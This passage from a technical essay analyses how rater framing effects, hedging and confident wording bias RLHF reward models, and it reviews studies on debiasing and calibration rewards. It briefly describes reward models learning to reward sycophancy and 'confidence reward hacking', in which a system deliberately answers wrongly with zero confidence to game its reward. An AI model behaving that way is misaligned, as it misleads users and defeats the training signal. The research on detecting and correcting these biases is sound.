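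One randomly assigned group would read as they liked. A second group would see each response one paragraph at a time and answer questions about the final paragraphs before choosing. De Langis and colleagues suggest comprehension questions like these to encourage people to finish reading. A third group should wait just as long but with no reading requirement, because a delay alone might make people more careful.

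The averaging model gives a specific prediction for this design. The weights below are invented, and the description and the prior each have a weight of 1, as before.

| Rater | Reading | Weight of the text | Gap caused by the tag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-expert | Free | 0.25 | 0.89 |
| Non-expert | Enforced | 0.5 | 0.80 |
| Expert | Free | 1 | 0.67 |
| Expert | Enforced | 3 | 0.40 |

Requiring people to read the full response reduces the gap by 0.09 for non-experts and 0.27 for experts. The larger reduction for experts is consistent with the idea that reading works by letting people judge the content. Equal reductions would have suggested that the requirement just made everyone take the task more seriously.

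Such differences are hard to detect. Suppose a gap of 1.0 corresponds to a tag effect of 14 percentage points. Enforced reading would then reduce the effect among experts from 9.3 to 5.6 points, a change of 3.7. With 400 judgments for each position of the tag in each reading group, or 1,600 in all, the standard error of that change is about 5 points. An 80% chance of detecting the change at the 5% significance level would require a standard error of about 1.3 points, and therefore about 22,000 independent judgments by experts. Letting each rater judge pairs with the tag in both positions would reduce that number, but a small study that found no benefit from reading would still be weak evidence that there is none.

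The experimenter should also vary whether the tag appears from the start or only after people have finished reading. A tag shown afterwards can't have changed their first reading, so a smaller effect in that condition would suggest that tags work partly by changing how people read. Mouse tracking could show whether raters skip more of a response when it is tagged as already checked.

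## What does a framing effect in the labels do to a reward model?

A tag does little harm to a reward model if its placement is random and the model never receives it as input. If tagged answers also tend to sound confident, the model learns to reward confident wording. No published experiment appears to have trained a reward model on labels collected with randomly placed tags, so these predictions come from the Bradley–Terry formula. Experiments with artificially altered labels test parts of the argument.

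### What the formula predicts

Suppose raters choose according to

P(A chosen over B) = σ(Δq + γΔc)

This is the formula from the tag-swap example, with the position of the tag (1 for A, −1 for B) now written as Δc. Δq is how much better A is than B when raters judge without tags. It replaces the difference between two scores because the scores a reward model learns may not match the quality of the responses.

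Suppose a pair has Δq = 1 and γ = 1, and a coin toss decides which response gets the tag. Raters choose A 88% of the time when A has the tag (σ(2) = 0.88) and 50% of the time when B has it (σ(0) = 0.5). The reward model receives the same two texts either way, so its best fit is the average, 69%. Without tags, raters would have chosen A 73% of the time. The learned margin is therefore ln(0.69/0.31) = 0.80 instead of 1.

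Random tags thus make raters look less decisive than they are, but A still scores higher than B. The order is preserved for every pair because the average choice rate always rises with Δq. With the weaker tag from the earlier example, γ = 0.28, the margin shrinks only to 0.98. If all margins shrank by the same fraction, a developer who picks the highest-scoring response would still pick the same one. In reinforcement learning, scores that are 20% smaller have the same effect as a 25% larger penalty for drifting from the starting model.

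*From Constitutions to Control* (2026) makes a similar point about reward models that score responses on a fixed list of named traits. Such a model has less capacity to learn a bias that depends on information outside the list.

The outcome is different if the tag always accompanies confident wording, which could easily happen if, for example, a system's internal certainty determines both the tag and whether the answer contains "certainly". Suppose two responses are equally good, but A is confidently worded and tagged, while B is plain and untagged. With γ = 1, raters choose A 73% of the time, and the reward model learns a margin of 1 in A's favour. The model can't attribute these choices to the tag, so it learns to reward the confident wording that tagged responses share. Even if B were better by 0.5, the model would score A higher by 0.5.

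A partial match also produces a margin. If the tag is beside the confident response in 80% of such pairs and beside the plain one in the other 20%, raters choose the confident response 64% of the time, and the margin is 0.57.

A developer who recorded the position of every tag could include γΔc when fitting the model and leave it out when scoring new responses. If the tags were assigned at random, this would restore the margin of 1 in the first example. It wouldn't work if the tag always accompanied confident wording, because the developer couldn't separate the effect of the tag from the effect of the words.

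When a claim is in the response text, the reward model can learn its effect without a tag. If adding "I am certain" makes raters favour a response as strongly as the tag did, the model learns the same margin of 1 from the words. The margin would be negative if raters disfavoured such phrases, as they slightly did in Zhou and colleagues' data.

Labels may not reflect what raters were told to value. In one test in *From Constitutions to Control*, the AI model Gemma judged responses according to Claude's written constitution, which explicitly discourages sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear. The reward model fitted to Gemma's preferences still gave sycophancy a positive weight.

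### How a small shift can grow

Collecting more labels will not remove a shift that always goes in the same direction. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) derives this for raters whose judgments change under stress. The paper proposes a hypothesis and reports no experiment, but its mathematics applies equally to tags. Suppose 20% of labels come from conditions that make raters 15 percentage points more likely to choose a certain kind of response. If raters would otherwise have been evenly split, the share of labels favoring such responses rises from 50% to 53%. A reward model that fits this share exactly learns a margin of 0.12 in favor of such responses.

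Errors that are equally likely to favour either response tend to cancel out as the number of labels grows, but the extra 3 points remain even if every rater judges independently.

Further training can then magnify the margin. An extra margin of Δr multiplies the odds of producing the favoured response over the other by e^(Δr/λ), where λ is the weight of the penalty for drifting from the starting model (written β in the earlier formula for the training goal). With λ = 0.1, a margin of 0.12 multiplies the odds by 3.3, so two responses that were equally likely become 77% and 23% likely relative to each other. If confident wording gained a margin of 0.28, the odds would be multiplied by about 16. These figures describe the theoretical end point of training, which real training may not reach. How common confident wording becomes overall also depends on the scores of all the other responses the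 system could give.

A balanced dataset may not stop a reward model from learning its raters' bias. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadé and Procaccia, 2026) studies raters who favour answers that agree with the user. A reward model can learn to reward agreement even when the prompts cover both sides of an issue, because raters favour agreement on each side. The proof requires the raters' average bias toward agreement to exceed a bound that grows with the reward model's error. By the same reasoning, including equal numbers of right and wrong confident answers would not stop a model from learning to reward confidence if raters favoured it in both.

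### Why held-out accuracy misses the bias

Developers commonly test a reward model on held-out labels, which are not used in training but come from the same kind of raters and interface as the training labels. If the held-out labels contain the same framing effect, a biased model can score higher on this test than an unbiased one.

Suppose plain response B is better than confident response A by 0.5, but A has a tag with γ = 1. Raters then choose A 62% of the time. A reward model that has learned to favour confident wording ranks A first and agrees with 62% of the held-out labels, while a model that correctly ranks B first agrees with 38%. If other raters judged the same pair in the blind condition, 62% would choose B and the two models' accuracies would be reversed.

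With random tags, the test instead makes a model look worse than it is. In the first example, a model that ranks A above B agrees with 69% of tagged labels but 73% of blind ones.

Blind labels would not expose a bias that comes from the wording itself, because raters would still read "I am certain". To detect that bias, a developer would have to change the wording of a response and compare the scores before and after. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) isolated features this way to test preference models, and found that the models' preferences conflicted with those of the human majority in 39.4% of evaluations.

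### Swapping labels at random

In addition to his experiment on people who defended answers they had rejected, Wu trained reward models on preference labels he had deliberately corrupted. He used a public Anthropic dataset with 160,800 training pairs and 8,552 test pairs. He swapped the chosen and rejected responses in a random 0%, 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of the training pairs and left the test labels unchanged. He did this with both DeBERTa, which has 86 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), and Gemma-2-2B, which has 2 billion.

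When Wu swapped about 16% of the labels for DeBERTa and 33% for Gemma, the average reward margin on the test pairs fell by half. Accuracy fell much more slowly. With 10% of the labels swapped, it was down only 0.9 percentage points, which a developer could easily overlook.

| Training labels swapped | Fall in accuracy (percentage points) | Test pairs that changed order |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 | 11.3% |
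| 30% | 4.5 | 20.4% |
| 50% | 17.4 | 43.7% |

The last column gives the share of test pairs that DeBERTa ranked differently after training on corrupted labels. At 10% corruption, this share was 11.3%. If the changes are measured against the model trained on clean labels, using the same test pairs, about 6 in every 100 pairs went from agreeing with the test label to disagreeing and about 5 in 100 went the other way, so overall accuracy changed little. Some pairs would probably have changed order even if Wu had retrained the model on clean labels from a different random starting point, so not all of the 11.3% is due to the label swaps.

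The smaller margins are partly what a Bradley–Terry model should produce, so they are less worrying than they sound. Swapping labels makes choices harder to predict, so a well-fitted model should predict them less confidently. For a nearly even pair, swapping a share s of the labels multiplies the ideal margin by 1 − 2s, so swapping 25% of them halves it. Wu's two figures fall on either side of that.

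The comparison also indicates how harmful random tags might be. In the example with Δq = 1 and γ = 1, the random tag lowered the rate of choosing A from 73% to 69%, the same effect as swapping about 9% of the labels for that pair. With γ = 0.28, the effect is equivalent to swapping less than 1% of them. If these equivalences hold across a whole dataset, a random tag of ordinary strength would have almost no visible effect on accuracy.

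*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) also found a gradual decline. Its reward model scored 0.804 on RewardBench, a standard test, when 25% of its training labels were random, 0.757 when half were, and 0.532 when all were. Randomizing half the labels is milder than swapping half, as Wu did, because a random label is sometimes right.

### Random swaps are not a framing effect

None of this shows what happens when raters consistently favour confidence. Suppose raters judge 100 pairs, each with one confident and one plain response of equal quality, and choose the confident one 50 times. If an experimenter swaps ten labels at random, the confident responses still win about 50 times and the learned margin stays near zero. If a framing effect changes ten choices from plain to confident, the confident responses win 60 times and the margin is 0.41. Both change ten labels, but only the framing effect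 leads the model to score confident responses higher.

Wu's results fit this distinction. As he swapped more labels, the share of test pairs that the model ranked correctly with high confidence fell from 39% to almost zero, but the share it ranked wrongly with high confidence did not rise. The model became less confident but did not learn the opposite preference. A strong framing effect should make the model rank some pairs wrongly with high confidence, by giving the worse answer a higher score when it is confidently worded.

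Even ordinary disagreement is spread less evenly than random swaps. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) points out that complex or ambiguous prompts lead to more of it. Wu therefore also swapped the labels of selected pairs, in one version the 30% with the smallest reward margins and in another the 30% with the largest. Swapping the close pairs nearly destroyed the signal in both models, while swapping the clear ones left it largely intact. For DeBERTa, 40% of test pairs changed order in the first version and 23% in the second.

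Wu says that close pairs contribute disproportionately to what a reward model learns. If so, tags could do more damage than their average effect suggests, because a tag changes the most choices when raters are almost evenly split. But the training penalty gives a reason to expect that reversing clear pairs would change the scores more. A reversed label has a penalty of 3.05 if the model's margin for that pair is 3, and only 0.74 if the margin is 0.1. Wu's result needs repeating, preferably with human judgments of which pairs are close.

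Randomly swapping labels can also affect what a model learns from the style of the text. The correlation between a response's length and its score was 0.16 in the DeBERTa model trained on clean labels, and it rose to 0.29 with 30% of labels swapped. Wu highlights a rise from 0.16 to 0.39 at 50%, but this compares an ordinary correlation with a rank correlation. The ordinary correlation at 50% was 0.15. Wu measured 13 surface features, such as punctuation and the number of sentences, but none captured confident wording, so it is unknown whether noisy labels make a model rely more on confidence, as they may for length.

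### What happens when developers use the scores

Wu used best-of-N selection to test whether corrupted reward models lead to worse answers. In this method, a system writes N responses to a prompt and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. A language model wrote 64 responses to each of 200 prompts. Each corrupted reward model then picked one response per prompt, with N ranging from 1 to 64, and the clean reward model scored the picks.

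Using the clean model to pick responses raised the average grade by 0.335. The gain shrank as Wu swapped more labels, and at 50% the model did no better than picking at random. This is expected, because randomly reversing half the labels leaves no information in them about which response is better.

Meanwhile, every corrupted model's own scores rose as N increased. This had to happen on average, because the highest of 64 scores is at least as high as the first, even if the scores are meaningless. So a rising reward isn't evidence that the answers are improving.

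The clean model is a weak measure of answer quality. It learned from the same dataset, so any bias the original raters shared would affect both its choices and its grades. If those raters disliked hedges, the clean model would give hedged answers low grades whether or not they were correct. Its 0.335 gain is also inflated, because a clean reward model both selected the responses and graded them. The experiment measures the damage from the added swaps but not from biases already in the data.

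Statistical tests could detect the corruption, but only by comparing several trained models or using a reference known to be clean, and developers usually have neither. Even large faults in preference data can go unnoticed. Wu describes a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset, that was found only when people inspected the data by hand months after its release. Correcting the bug changed the preferred response in nearly half of the examples.

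### Giving suspect labels less weight

Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, tested a way to correct systematic bias after the labels have been collected. They start from a version of the Bradley–Terry model with an extra parameter:

P(A chosen over B) = σ(β(r(A) − r(B)))

β sets how closely choices follow the scores. It is unrelated to the β in the training goal, and does the same job as α in Dandekar and colleagues' model of driving preferences. Developers normally use the same β for every label. A different fixed value wouldn't help with bias, because the fitted scores can simply stretch or shrink to compensate, leaving the ranking unchanged.

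Horter and colleagues instead give each label its own value:

β = σ(k(θ − D))

D is the estimated probability that a cognitive bias influenced the choice. θ is the value of D at which a label loses half its weight, and k sets how abruptly the weight falls. In the larger experiment, k was 30 and θ was 0.4. With these settings, a label with D = 0.2 has a weight β of 0.998, while one with D = 0.6 has a β of 0.002 and almost no influence on the scores.

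A language model estimated D. In the larger experiment, this was a small model, Mistral-7B-Instruct. It was used to pick the more biased response in each pair, once in each order to cancel any effect of their order. Since it was systematically wrong about some biases, the researchers used 20 annotated examples of each bias to find where its answers should be reversed.

The questions came from Malberg and colleagues' dataset of managerial decisions, which they built to test language models for 30 biases. Horter and colleagues left out stereotyping and reduced each question to two options, one consistent with the right answer and one with the bias. Instead of collecting preferences from people, they created four labels for each question, three favouring the biased option and one favouring the right one. They trained a reward model on these labels, used it to train a language model, and tested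 that language model on 2,900 new questions.

The trained model gave the right answer 67.6% of the time with adjusted weights, but only about 2% of the time when every label had the same fixed β. The same language model scored 42.4% without this training, and guessing between the two options would give 50%. The training did not significantly change performance on TruthfulQA, a general test of truthfulness. A second language model, Qwen3-8B, improved from 45.8% to 60.0%.

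The formula predicts the near-total failure with fixed weights. When the labels favour the biased option three to one, that option gets a margin of ln 3, or 1.10, on every question, and further training turns this consistent margin into a near-certain choice.

The researchers also varied how many labels favoured the biased option, and these results show where the improvement came from.

| Biased labels for each correct one | Right answers, fixed β | Right answers, adjusted β |
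|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

In the first row, each question had one label favoring each option, so the labels contained no information about which was right. The model could reach 82.7% only because the detector distinguished the options, picking the more biased one in 82.2% of validation pairs. Here the method was essentially training the model to reproduce the detector's output, and a developer with such a good detector might reasonably ask what the human labels add.

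The method also depends on how well the detector identifies each kind of bias. Accuracy rose by more than 80 percentage points over fixed β for all 21 biases that the detector identified correctly more than 85% of the time. It rose by no more than 1 point for the four biases that the detector identified correctly less than 55% of the time. Horter and colleagues added noise to the detector's estimates and found that the adjusted weights still helped more than they harmed when the detector was right only 57% of the time. But they only recalculated the weights for this test and did not train new models on them.

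Their other experiment used a dataset called BRU, which had only 205 questions, 21 of them for testing. Accuracy was 49.2% with adjusted weights and 9% to 10% with fixed ones. The 8-point advantage over the untrained model was not statistically significant. A stronger detector, ChatGPT 5.2 Thinking, was right about 98% of the pairs, so detector errors probably didn't cause the modest result.

### Would this work for tags?

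The managerial dataset includes the framing effect, but Horter and colleagues show results for individual biases only in a heat map and discuss no separate figure for framing. The improvement varied so much between biases that the 67.6% average is a poor guide to the result for framing. Even a good result would apply to multiple-choice questions about management decisions, not to a choice between two AI responses with a tag beside one of them.

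A single choice doesn't reveal the rater's reason, so a detector that receives only the prompt, the responses and the choice can't determine whether a tag caused that choice.

Suppose the detector does have information about the tags. 100 raters compare two equally good responses, a confident one with a tag of strength γ = 1 and a plain one without a tag. About 73 choose the confident response, and 50 of them would have done so without the tag. The tag therefore caused 23 of the 73 choices, so a perfectly calibrated detector would assign each of the 73 a D of 0.32. With k = 30 and θ = 0.4, the formula gives these labels a β of 0.93. The margin in favour of confident wording falls only from 1 to 0.97.

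A more sensitive detector would cause the opposite problem. If it assigned a D of 0.6 to every choice of the confident response, those 73 labels would lose nearly all their weight, while the 27 choices of the plain response would keep theirs. The reward model would then learn a margin of about 5.7 against confident wording. Reducing the weight this much is appropriate in Horter and colleagues' data because the biased option there is always wrong, but a confident answer may well be right.

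A developer could choose other values of k and θ. In this example, the margin falls to zero if each choice of the confident response has a β of 0.37, or e^(−γ), because 73 labels at that weight balance 27 at full weight. To find that value, the developer would first have to measure γ by placing tags at random.

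## Do reward models favour confident wording, and can this be corrected?

Most of the reward models tested score an answer lower when it contains a hedge. Some also score an answer higher when it ends with a high confidence figure, even if the answer is bad. Developers can reduce both biases after training, usually with little loss of accuracy. It is less clear that human raters caused these biases, because a reward model's bias can be much larger than the bias in its preference data and can involve wording that rarely appears in that data.

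### A penalty on doubt

Zhou and colleagues counted hedges in four preference datasets and also tested a reward model trained on them, a DeBERTa model from the open-source project OpenAssistant. They gave it questions about the capitals of various countries and had it score only the opening words of a response, such as "I think it's". Across 183 pairs of questions and openings, plain openings averaged 4.03, those with strengtheners 0.82, and those with hedges −1.86.

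Strengtheners such as "I'm certain" scored 3.21 points lower than plain openings, and hedges such as "I think" scored 5.89 points lower. A chat system trained on this reward model's scores would therefore learn to leave out comments on its certainty. If it had to make one, for example because a user asked how sure it was, the 2.68-point gap would favour a strengthener over a hedge.

This fits what Zhou and colleagues found in the GPT-3 and LLaMA-2 families of chat systems, which used more hedges than strengtheners before RLHF and more strengtheners than hedges after it.

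The model's penalty for hedging is in the same direction as the raters' preference but much larger. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a gap of 5.89 means that 99.7% of raters would choose the plain version. In the labels, raters chose plain texts only 9% more often than hedged ones. The test may explain part of the difference, because a hedge is a small part of a full answer but almost all of a three-word opening, and the model's training data probably contained few unfinished answers. The order of the three scores is therefore more informative than their size.

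Zhou and colleagues suggested adding more varied expressions of doubt to the training data, but they didn't test this.

### A confidence score at the end of an answer

Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, studied confidence given as a number. They took pairs of responses from RewardBench, each with a better ("chosen") and a worse ("rejected") response. They added an instruction asking for a confidence score from 0 to 10, and put a line such as "Confidence: 8" at the end of each response. The scores were random numbers, from 7 to 10 for high confidence and from 0 to 3 for low. They then tested the reward models on four comparisons.

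| Comparison | One response | The other response |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | Chosen | Rejected |
| Confidence reversed | Chosen, low score | Rejected, high score |
| Same chosen text | Chosen, high score | Chosen, low score |
| Same rejected text | Rejected, high score | Rejected, low score |

The main tests used the reward model ArmoRM and Tulu 2, a chat system trained by direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO trains a system on preference labels without a separate reward model, and the trained system's own probabilities can serve as scores. Both models usually ranked the original pairs correctly, but reversing the confidence scores made them rank many more of the rejected responses higher. When the two texts were identical, both models consistently favoured the copy with the higher confidence score, even if the text was a rejected response.

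That last result is the most worrying, because a bad answer is where a low score would be appropriate.

Raters probably didn't directly teach the models to favour high confidence scores. Leng and colleagues point out that preference datasets rarely contain prompts that ask for confidence scores or responses that give them. The models may have learned to penalise hedges and extended this to low scores. Or they may treat "Confidence: 9" like a high mark, an association a language model could have learned from ordinary text before it was trained on preference labels. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations.

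### Correcting the scores during training

Leng and colleagues tested two remedies, both built on proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common algorithm for the reinforcement learning stage. PPO-M changes the reward model. It starts with an existing one and trains it further on chosen and rejected responses with high and low confidence scores attached. The training penalty for each pair is

−log σ(R(chosen, high) − R(chosen, low)) − log σ(R(rejected, low) − R(rejected, high))

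where R is the reward model's score. If a high confidence figure adds 1 point to every response, the two terms are 0.31 and 1.31, or 1.63 in total before rounding. If it adds 1 point to chosen responses and takes 1 point from rejected ones, the total is only 0.63. Training therefore pushes the model towards the second pattern. The method needs no answer key because it treats every chosen response as good, so any mistakes in the labels carry over.

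PPO-C leaves the reward model alone and changes how training uses its scores. It removes the confidence statement, scores the remaining text, and compares this score r with a running average m of recent scores. The final reward is

r + 2(r − m)(s − 0.5)

where s is the stated confidence, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. With m = 1, an answer that scores 2 earns 2.8 if the stated confidence is 0.9 and 1.4 if it is 0.2. An answer that scores 0 earns −0.8 and 0.6 respectively.

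This formula doesn't reward accurate statements of confidence. The reward is linear in the claimed confidence, s, so the best claim is always 1 for an answer expected to score above average and 0 for one expected to score below it. A system that is 70% sure gets no extra reward for saying 70%. At s = 0, the reward equals m regardless of the answer's quality, so improving the answer doesn't increase it.

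Both methods still brought stated confidence closer to actual accuracy in practice. To measure expected calibration error, Leng and colleagues grouped answers by stated confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and the share of right answers in each group. The table gives this error in percentage points for Llama3-8B answering without step-by-step reasoning.

| Training | Common-sense questions | TruthfulQA | Science questions |
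|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 20.8 | 46.1 | 9.3 |
| Ordinary PPO | 17.3 | 42.5 | 6.8 |
| Ordinary reward model, with requests for confidence | 22.2 | 54.8 | 9.6 |
| PPO-M | 12.1 | 39.9 | 2.7 |
| PPO-C | 4.6 | 34.9 | 3.2 |

The fairest comparison is between the third and fourth rows, which used the same training prompts but different reward models. Correcting the reward model lowered the error by 7 to 15 points, which is good evidence that its bias had made the system overconfident.

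Leng and colleagues also say that ordinary PPO makes calibration worse. Their results for Llama3-8B don't clearly support this, because calibration error fell on four of the six question sets when the model answered without step-by-step reasoning. In the table, the error rose above its starting level only when training included requests for confidence scores and used the biased reward model to judge them.

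A system can have a low calibration error even if its confidence figures don't separate right answers from wrong ones. If it gives every answer 77% confidence and is right 77% of the time, it has no calibration error, but its figures are useless for choosing between two answers. A second measure, AUC, is the chance that a random right answer has a higher stated confidence than a random wrong one, counting ties as half. On the common-sense questions, AUC was 0.58 after ordinary PPO, 0.56 after PPO-M and 0.58 after PPO-C. The improvement in calibration on those questions therefore seems to have come from lowering confidence in general.

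Neither method made the model much worse in other respects. Accuracy on the common-sense questions was 77% with both, compared with 76% after ordinary PPO. On MT-Bench, a conversation test, PPO-M scored 8.05 and PPO-C 7.87, compared with 8.00 for ordinary PPO.

### Newer reward models still penalise hedges

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on four sets of questions with known answers. The models included the OpenAssistant model from Zhou and colleagues' experiment and Skywork-Llama-8B, which led the RewardBench 2 leaderboard at the time. Each answer appeared either on its own or after the words "I'm not entirely sure, but I think".

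One group of researchers argued that a competent reward model should rank a plain right answer first, followed by a hedged right answer, a hedged wrong answer and a plain wrong answer. The models they tested often broke this order. When Skywork-Llama-8B compared plain and hedged wrong answers to mathematics questions, it scored the plain one higher 99.3% of the time.

That percentage doesn't show how much the hedge affected the score, because the answers were otherwise the same and even a tiny difference would decide every comparison. Comparing a hedged right answer with a plain wrong one is more informative, because the wrong answer can win only if the penalty for hedging is larger than the reward for being right. In this test, Skywork-Llama-8B scored the right answer higher only 46% of the time, averaged over the four question sets. The reported penalty implies that this figure would be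 about 73% without the hedge.

The table shows, in percentage points, how far accuracy fell when the right answer was hedged, before and after a correction, and how the correction changed accuracy on RewardBench 2.

| Reward model | Hedging penalty before | Hedging penalty after | Change on RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant DeBERTa | 9.4 | −3.6 | −2.2 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 30.6 | −1.5 | +0.1 |
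| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 23.1 | 1.8 | +0.6 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 22.6 | 0.5 | −0.2 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 27.1 | 0.8 | −0.1 |

The old OpenAssistant model has the smallest penalty, but it chose the right answer only about half the time even without hedges, so it had little accuracy to lose.

The bias also wasn't uniform. On PlausibleQA, a set of factual questions with believable wrong answers, AllenAI-Llama-8B favoured the hedged version of a wrong answer 63% of the time. All five models are freely available and fairly small, so the results may not apply to the reward models that leading companies use privately.

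Fein and colleagues did not trace the hedging penalty to the labels. Their results on length suggest that attempts to clean up training data can create a new bias. The OpenAssistant model favoured long answers. The newer models were trained on data curated to remove that preference, and often penalised length instead. AllenAI-Llama-8B scored the right answer to a mathematics question above a wrong one 81% of the time when the right answer was concise, but only 56% of the time when it was verbose. Whether curation also affected how these models score hedges is unknown.

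### Removing the hedging direction

The correction works on the numbers inside the reward model. Just before producing a score, the model represents the prompt and response as a long list of numbers, h. Fein and colleagues computed the average list for hedged answers and the average list for the same answers without hedges. They subtracted the second from the first and rescaled the result to length 1. This gives a direction, p, that represents hedging. They then replaced h with

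h − α(p·h)p

The product p·h measures how far h extends in the hedging direction. The formula removes all of that component when α = 1 and half of it when α = 0.5.

Suppose a reward model represents each answer with two numbers, the first for quality and the second for hedging, and its score is the first minus half the second. An unhedged answer, (2, 0), scores 2, while the same answer with a hedge, (2, 3), scores 0.5. Projecting out the direction p = (0, 1) sets the second number to zero, so both versions score 2.

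The method can do harm if the hedging direction overlaps with quality. With p = (−0.6, 0.8), removing it has the same effect as cutting the weight on quality from 1 to 0.4. Fein and colleagues reduced this risk by using the same questions and answers in both averages, so that little except the hedge differed. They needed only 500 example questions for most of the question sets and, unlike methods that reweight biased labels, did not have to retrain the model.

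As the table shows, the correction almost eliminated the hedging penalty in the four newer models and changed their accuracy on RewardBench 2 by at most 0.6 points. However, the formal statistical test only ruled out an accuracy loss of 5 points or more, which is about the gap between the first and fifth models on the leaderboard.

Accuracy doesn't capture every drawback. In one Skywork model, the average gap between the scores of chosen and rejected responses shrank from 20.2 to 5.2. The ranking can stay the same, but if all gaps shrank by the same fraction, further training would proceed as if the penalty for drifting from the starting model were almost four times as strong.

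Fein and colleagues also checked whether the direction captured more than one stock phrase. In 257 cases from RewardBench 2, the correction changed which response the reward model ranked first. GPT-5.1 rated how much uncertainty each response expressed, on a scale from 1 to 10. The responses ranked first after the correction averaged 3.29, while those ranked first before it averaged 2.40. The correction therefore affects other expressions of doubt, though these ratings don't show that the responses it moved into first place were better answers.

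In another test, they added "low", "medium" or "high" confidence to responses, avoiding numbers because some models favoured particular points on a numerical scale. They measured how strongly a reward model's preference for higher confidence correlated with it getting the question right. For Skywork-Qwen-8B, this correlation rose from 0.18 to 0.39 when they removed the confidence directions completely. For Skywork-Llama-8B, complete removal lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13, while removing half left it unchanged at 0.35.

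A preference for high confidence can therefore help indicate whether an answer is right. Developers have to find a suitable strength for this preference in each model, which requires some questions with known answers.

The method worked badly for sycophancy. On one question set, AllenAI-Llama-8B accepted users' wrong suggestions 55% of the time before the correction and 52% after it. But its acceptance of right suggestions on questions it would otherwise have got wrong fell from 78% to 20%. The direction for agreeing with users evidently overlapped with information the model needed.

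### Where reward models and people disagree

People didn't judge the same pairs as the reward models in any of these tests, so the tests can't show how far the models depart from human preferences. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* made that comparison for five other features: length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. For each feature, a language model rewrote responses to 100 queries to exaggerate that feature, then rewrote the results to remove the exaggeration. Because both versions were rewritten, the side effects of rewriting should partly cancel out. Three people judged each pair.

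The experiment used two measures. *Skew* is the share of pairs in which a model favours the exaggerated version. *Miscalibration*, as the paper calls it, is the share of pairs in which the model disagrees with most of the human judges. The two can differ a lot. For sycophancy, the reward models and the people favoured the exaggerated version at about the same rate, but often in different pairs, so they disagreed 40.6% of the time.

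Four reward models trained on the same collection of preference data disagreed with the human majority more than 50% of the time on average for both vagueness and jargon, which is worse than chance. For list formatting, they disagreed about 15% of the time. Across all five features, people slightly disfavoured answers with more of a feature on average (correlation of −0.12), while a reward model favoured them (+0.36).

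Conflict rates somewhat exaggerate the models' faults, because a majority of three people is a noisy standard. If each person has a 70% chance of giving the verdict most people would give, the majority of three will give it 78% of the time. Even a perfect reward model would then conflict with the majority on 22% of pairs. This kind of noise pushes the rate towards 50% but not beyond it. Ties could push it further, since the published formula counts a tie as a vote against the exaggerated version.

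The training data helps explain the result for jargon. When only one response in a pair contained jargon, raters chose the one with jargon 54.4% of the time. A Bradley–Terry model that learned exactly this preference would give the response with jargon a 0.18 higher score if the pair differed in nothing else. It would therefore rank that response first in every such pair, even with no error in training.

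This explains the exaggeration, but the models also favoured jargon when people didn't. People liked jargon less in the rewritten pairs than the original labels suggested. In ordinary responses, technical terms may accompany real expertise, so a reward model can learn to reward the terms when people were choosing the expertise. Reward models could overvalue confident wording in the same way if correct answers tend to sound more confident. This is a conjecture, because the experiment did not test confident wording, and a vague answer doesn't necessarily express doubt.

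The remedy in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* was to add new training pairs. The experimenters took pairs in which neither response had the unwanted feature, rewrote the rejected response to include it, and kept the chosen response as the winner. Further training on these pairs lowered the average conflict rate from 39.4% to 32.5% and barely changed overall scores on RewardBench.

Results varied widely around the average. Conflict fell by 22.8 points for vagueness, 17.1 for jargon and 3.4 for length, but rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for list formatting and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy. The original models had favoured lists about as often as people did, and sycophantic responses slightly less often, so penalising these features moved the models further from human judgments. The same could happen with confidence. If the losing response in every new pair contained "certainly", the model would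 learn to penalise the word even when the certainty was justified.

### Rewarding accurate confidence

If someone can check the answers, developers can reward the system for being right and for stating an accurate probability, rather than rely on a reward model's reaction to confident wording. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) analysed when such rewards give the right incentives in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*. In their setting, a system gives an answer and a confidence c between 0 and 1, and earns f(c) if the answer is right and g(c) if it is wrong.

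One suitable scheme uses the Brier score, the same squared-error penalty as in the earlier example of paying raters for their probabilities:

f(c) = 1 − (1 − c)² and g(c) = −c²

For an answer with probability p of being right and stated confidence c, the expected reward is 2pc − c², which is highest when c = p. With p = 0.7, the expected reward is 0.49 for stating 70%, 0.40 for claiming certainty, and 0.33 for stating 30%. In general, misstating the probability lowers the expected reward by (c − p)².

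The 1 in f(c), the reward for being right, is essential. Without it, an honest system with a 70% chance of being right would have an expected reward of −0.21, but could get 0 by deliberately giving a wrong answer and stating zero confidence. Tan and colleagues call this confidence reward hacking. With the 1, an honest system's expected reward is p², where p is its chance of being right, so an answer more likely to be right always has a higher expected reward.

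They also derived a general condition under which a system cannot gain by misstating its confidence. The slopes of the two rewards, f′ and g′, must satisfy

f′(c)/(c − 1) = g′(c)/c = h(c), with h(c) never positive

The expected reward then changes with c at the rate h(c)(c − p). If h(c) is negative, the reward rises until c reaches p and falls after that, so it is highest only when the stated confidence is honest. For the Brier scheme, h(c) is −2 everywhere. A simple reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one has h(c) = 0, so misstating confidence doesn't change the expected reward. A right answer must also receive at least as much reward as a wrong one when confidence is close to zero, so that deliberate mistakes bring no gain.

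Schemes that meet these conditions can still differ in how they penalise overstated and understated confidence. The Brier scheme penalises both equally. Another scheme sets f(c) = c and g(c) = c + ln(1 − c). With p = 0.7, claiming 90% lowers the expected reward by 0.13 compared with claiming 70%, while claiming 50% lowers it by only 0.05. A developer who worries that people trust confident wrong answers might prefer this scheme.

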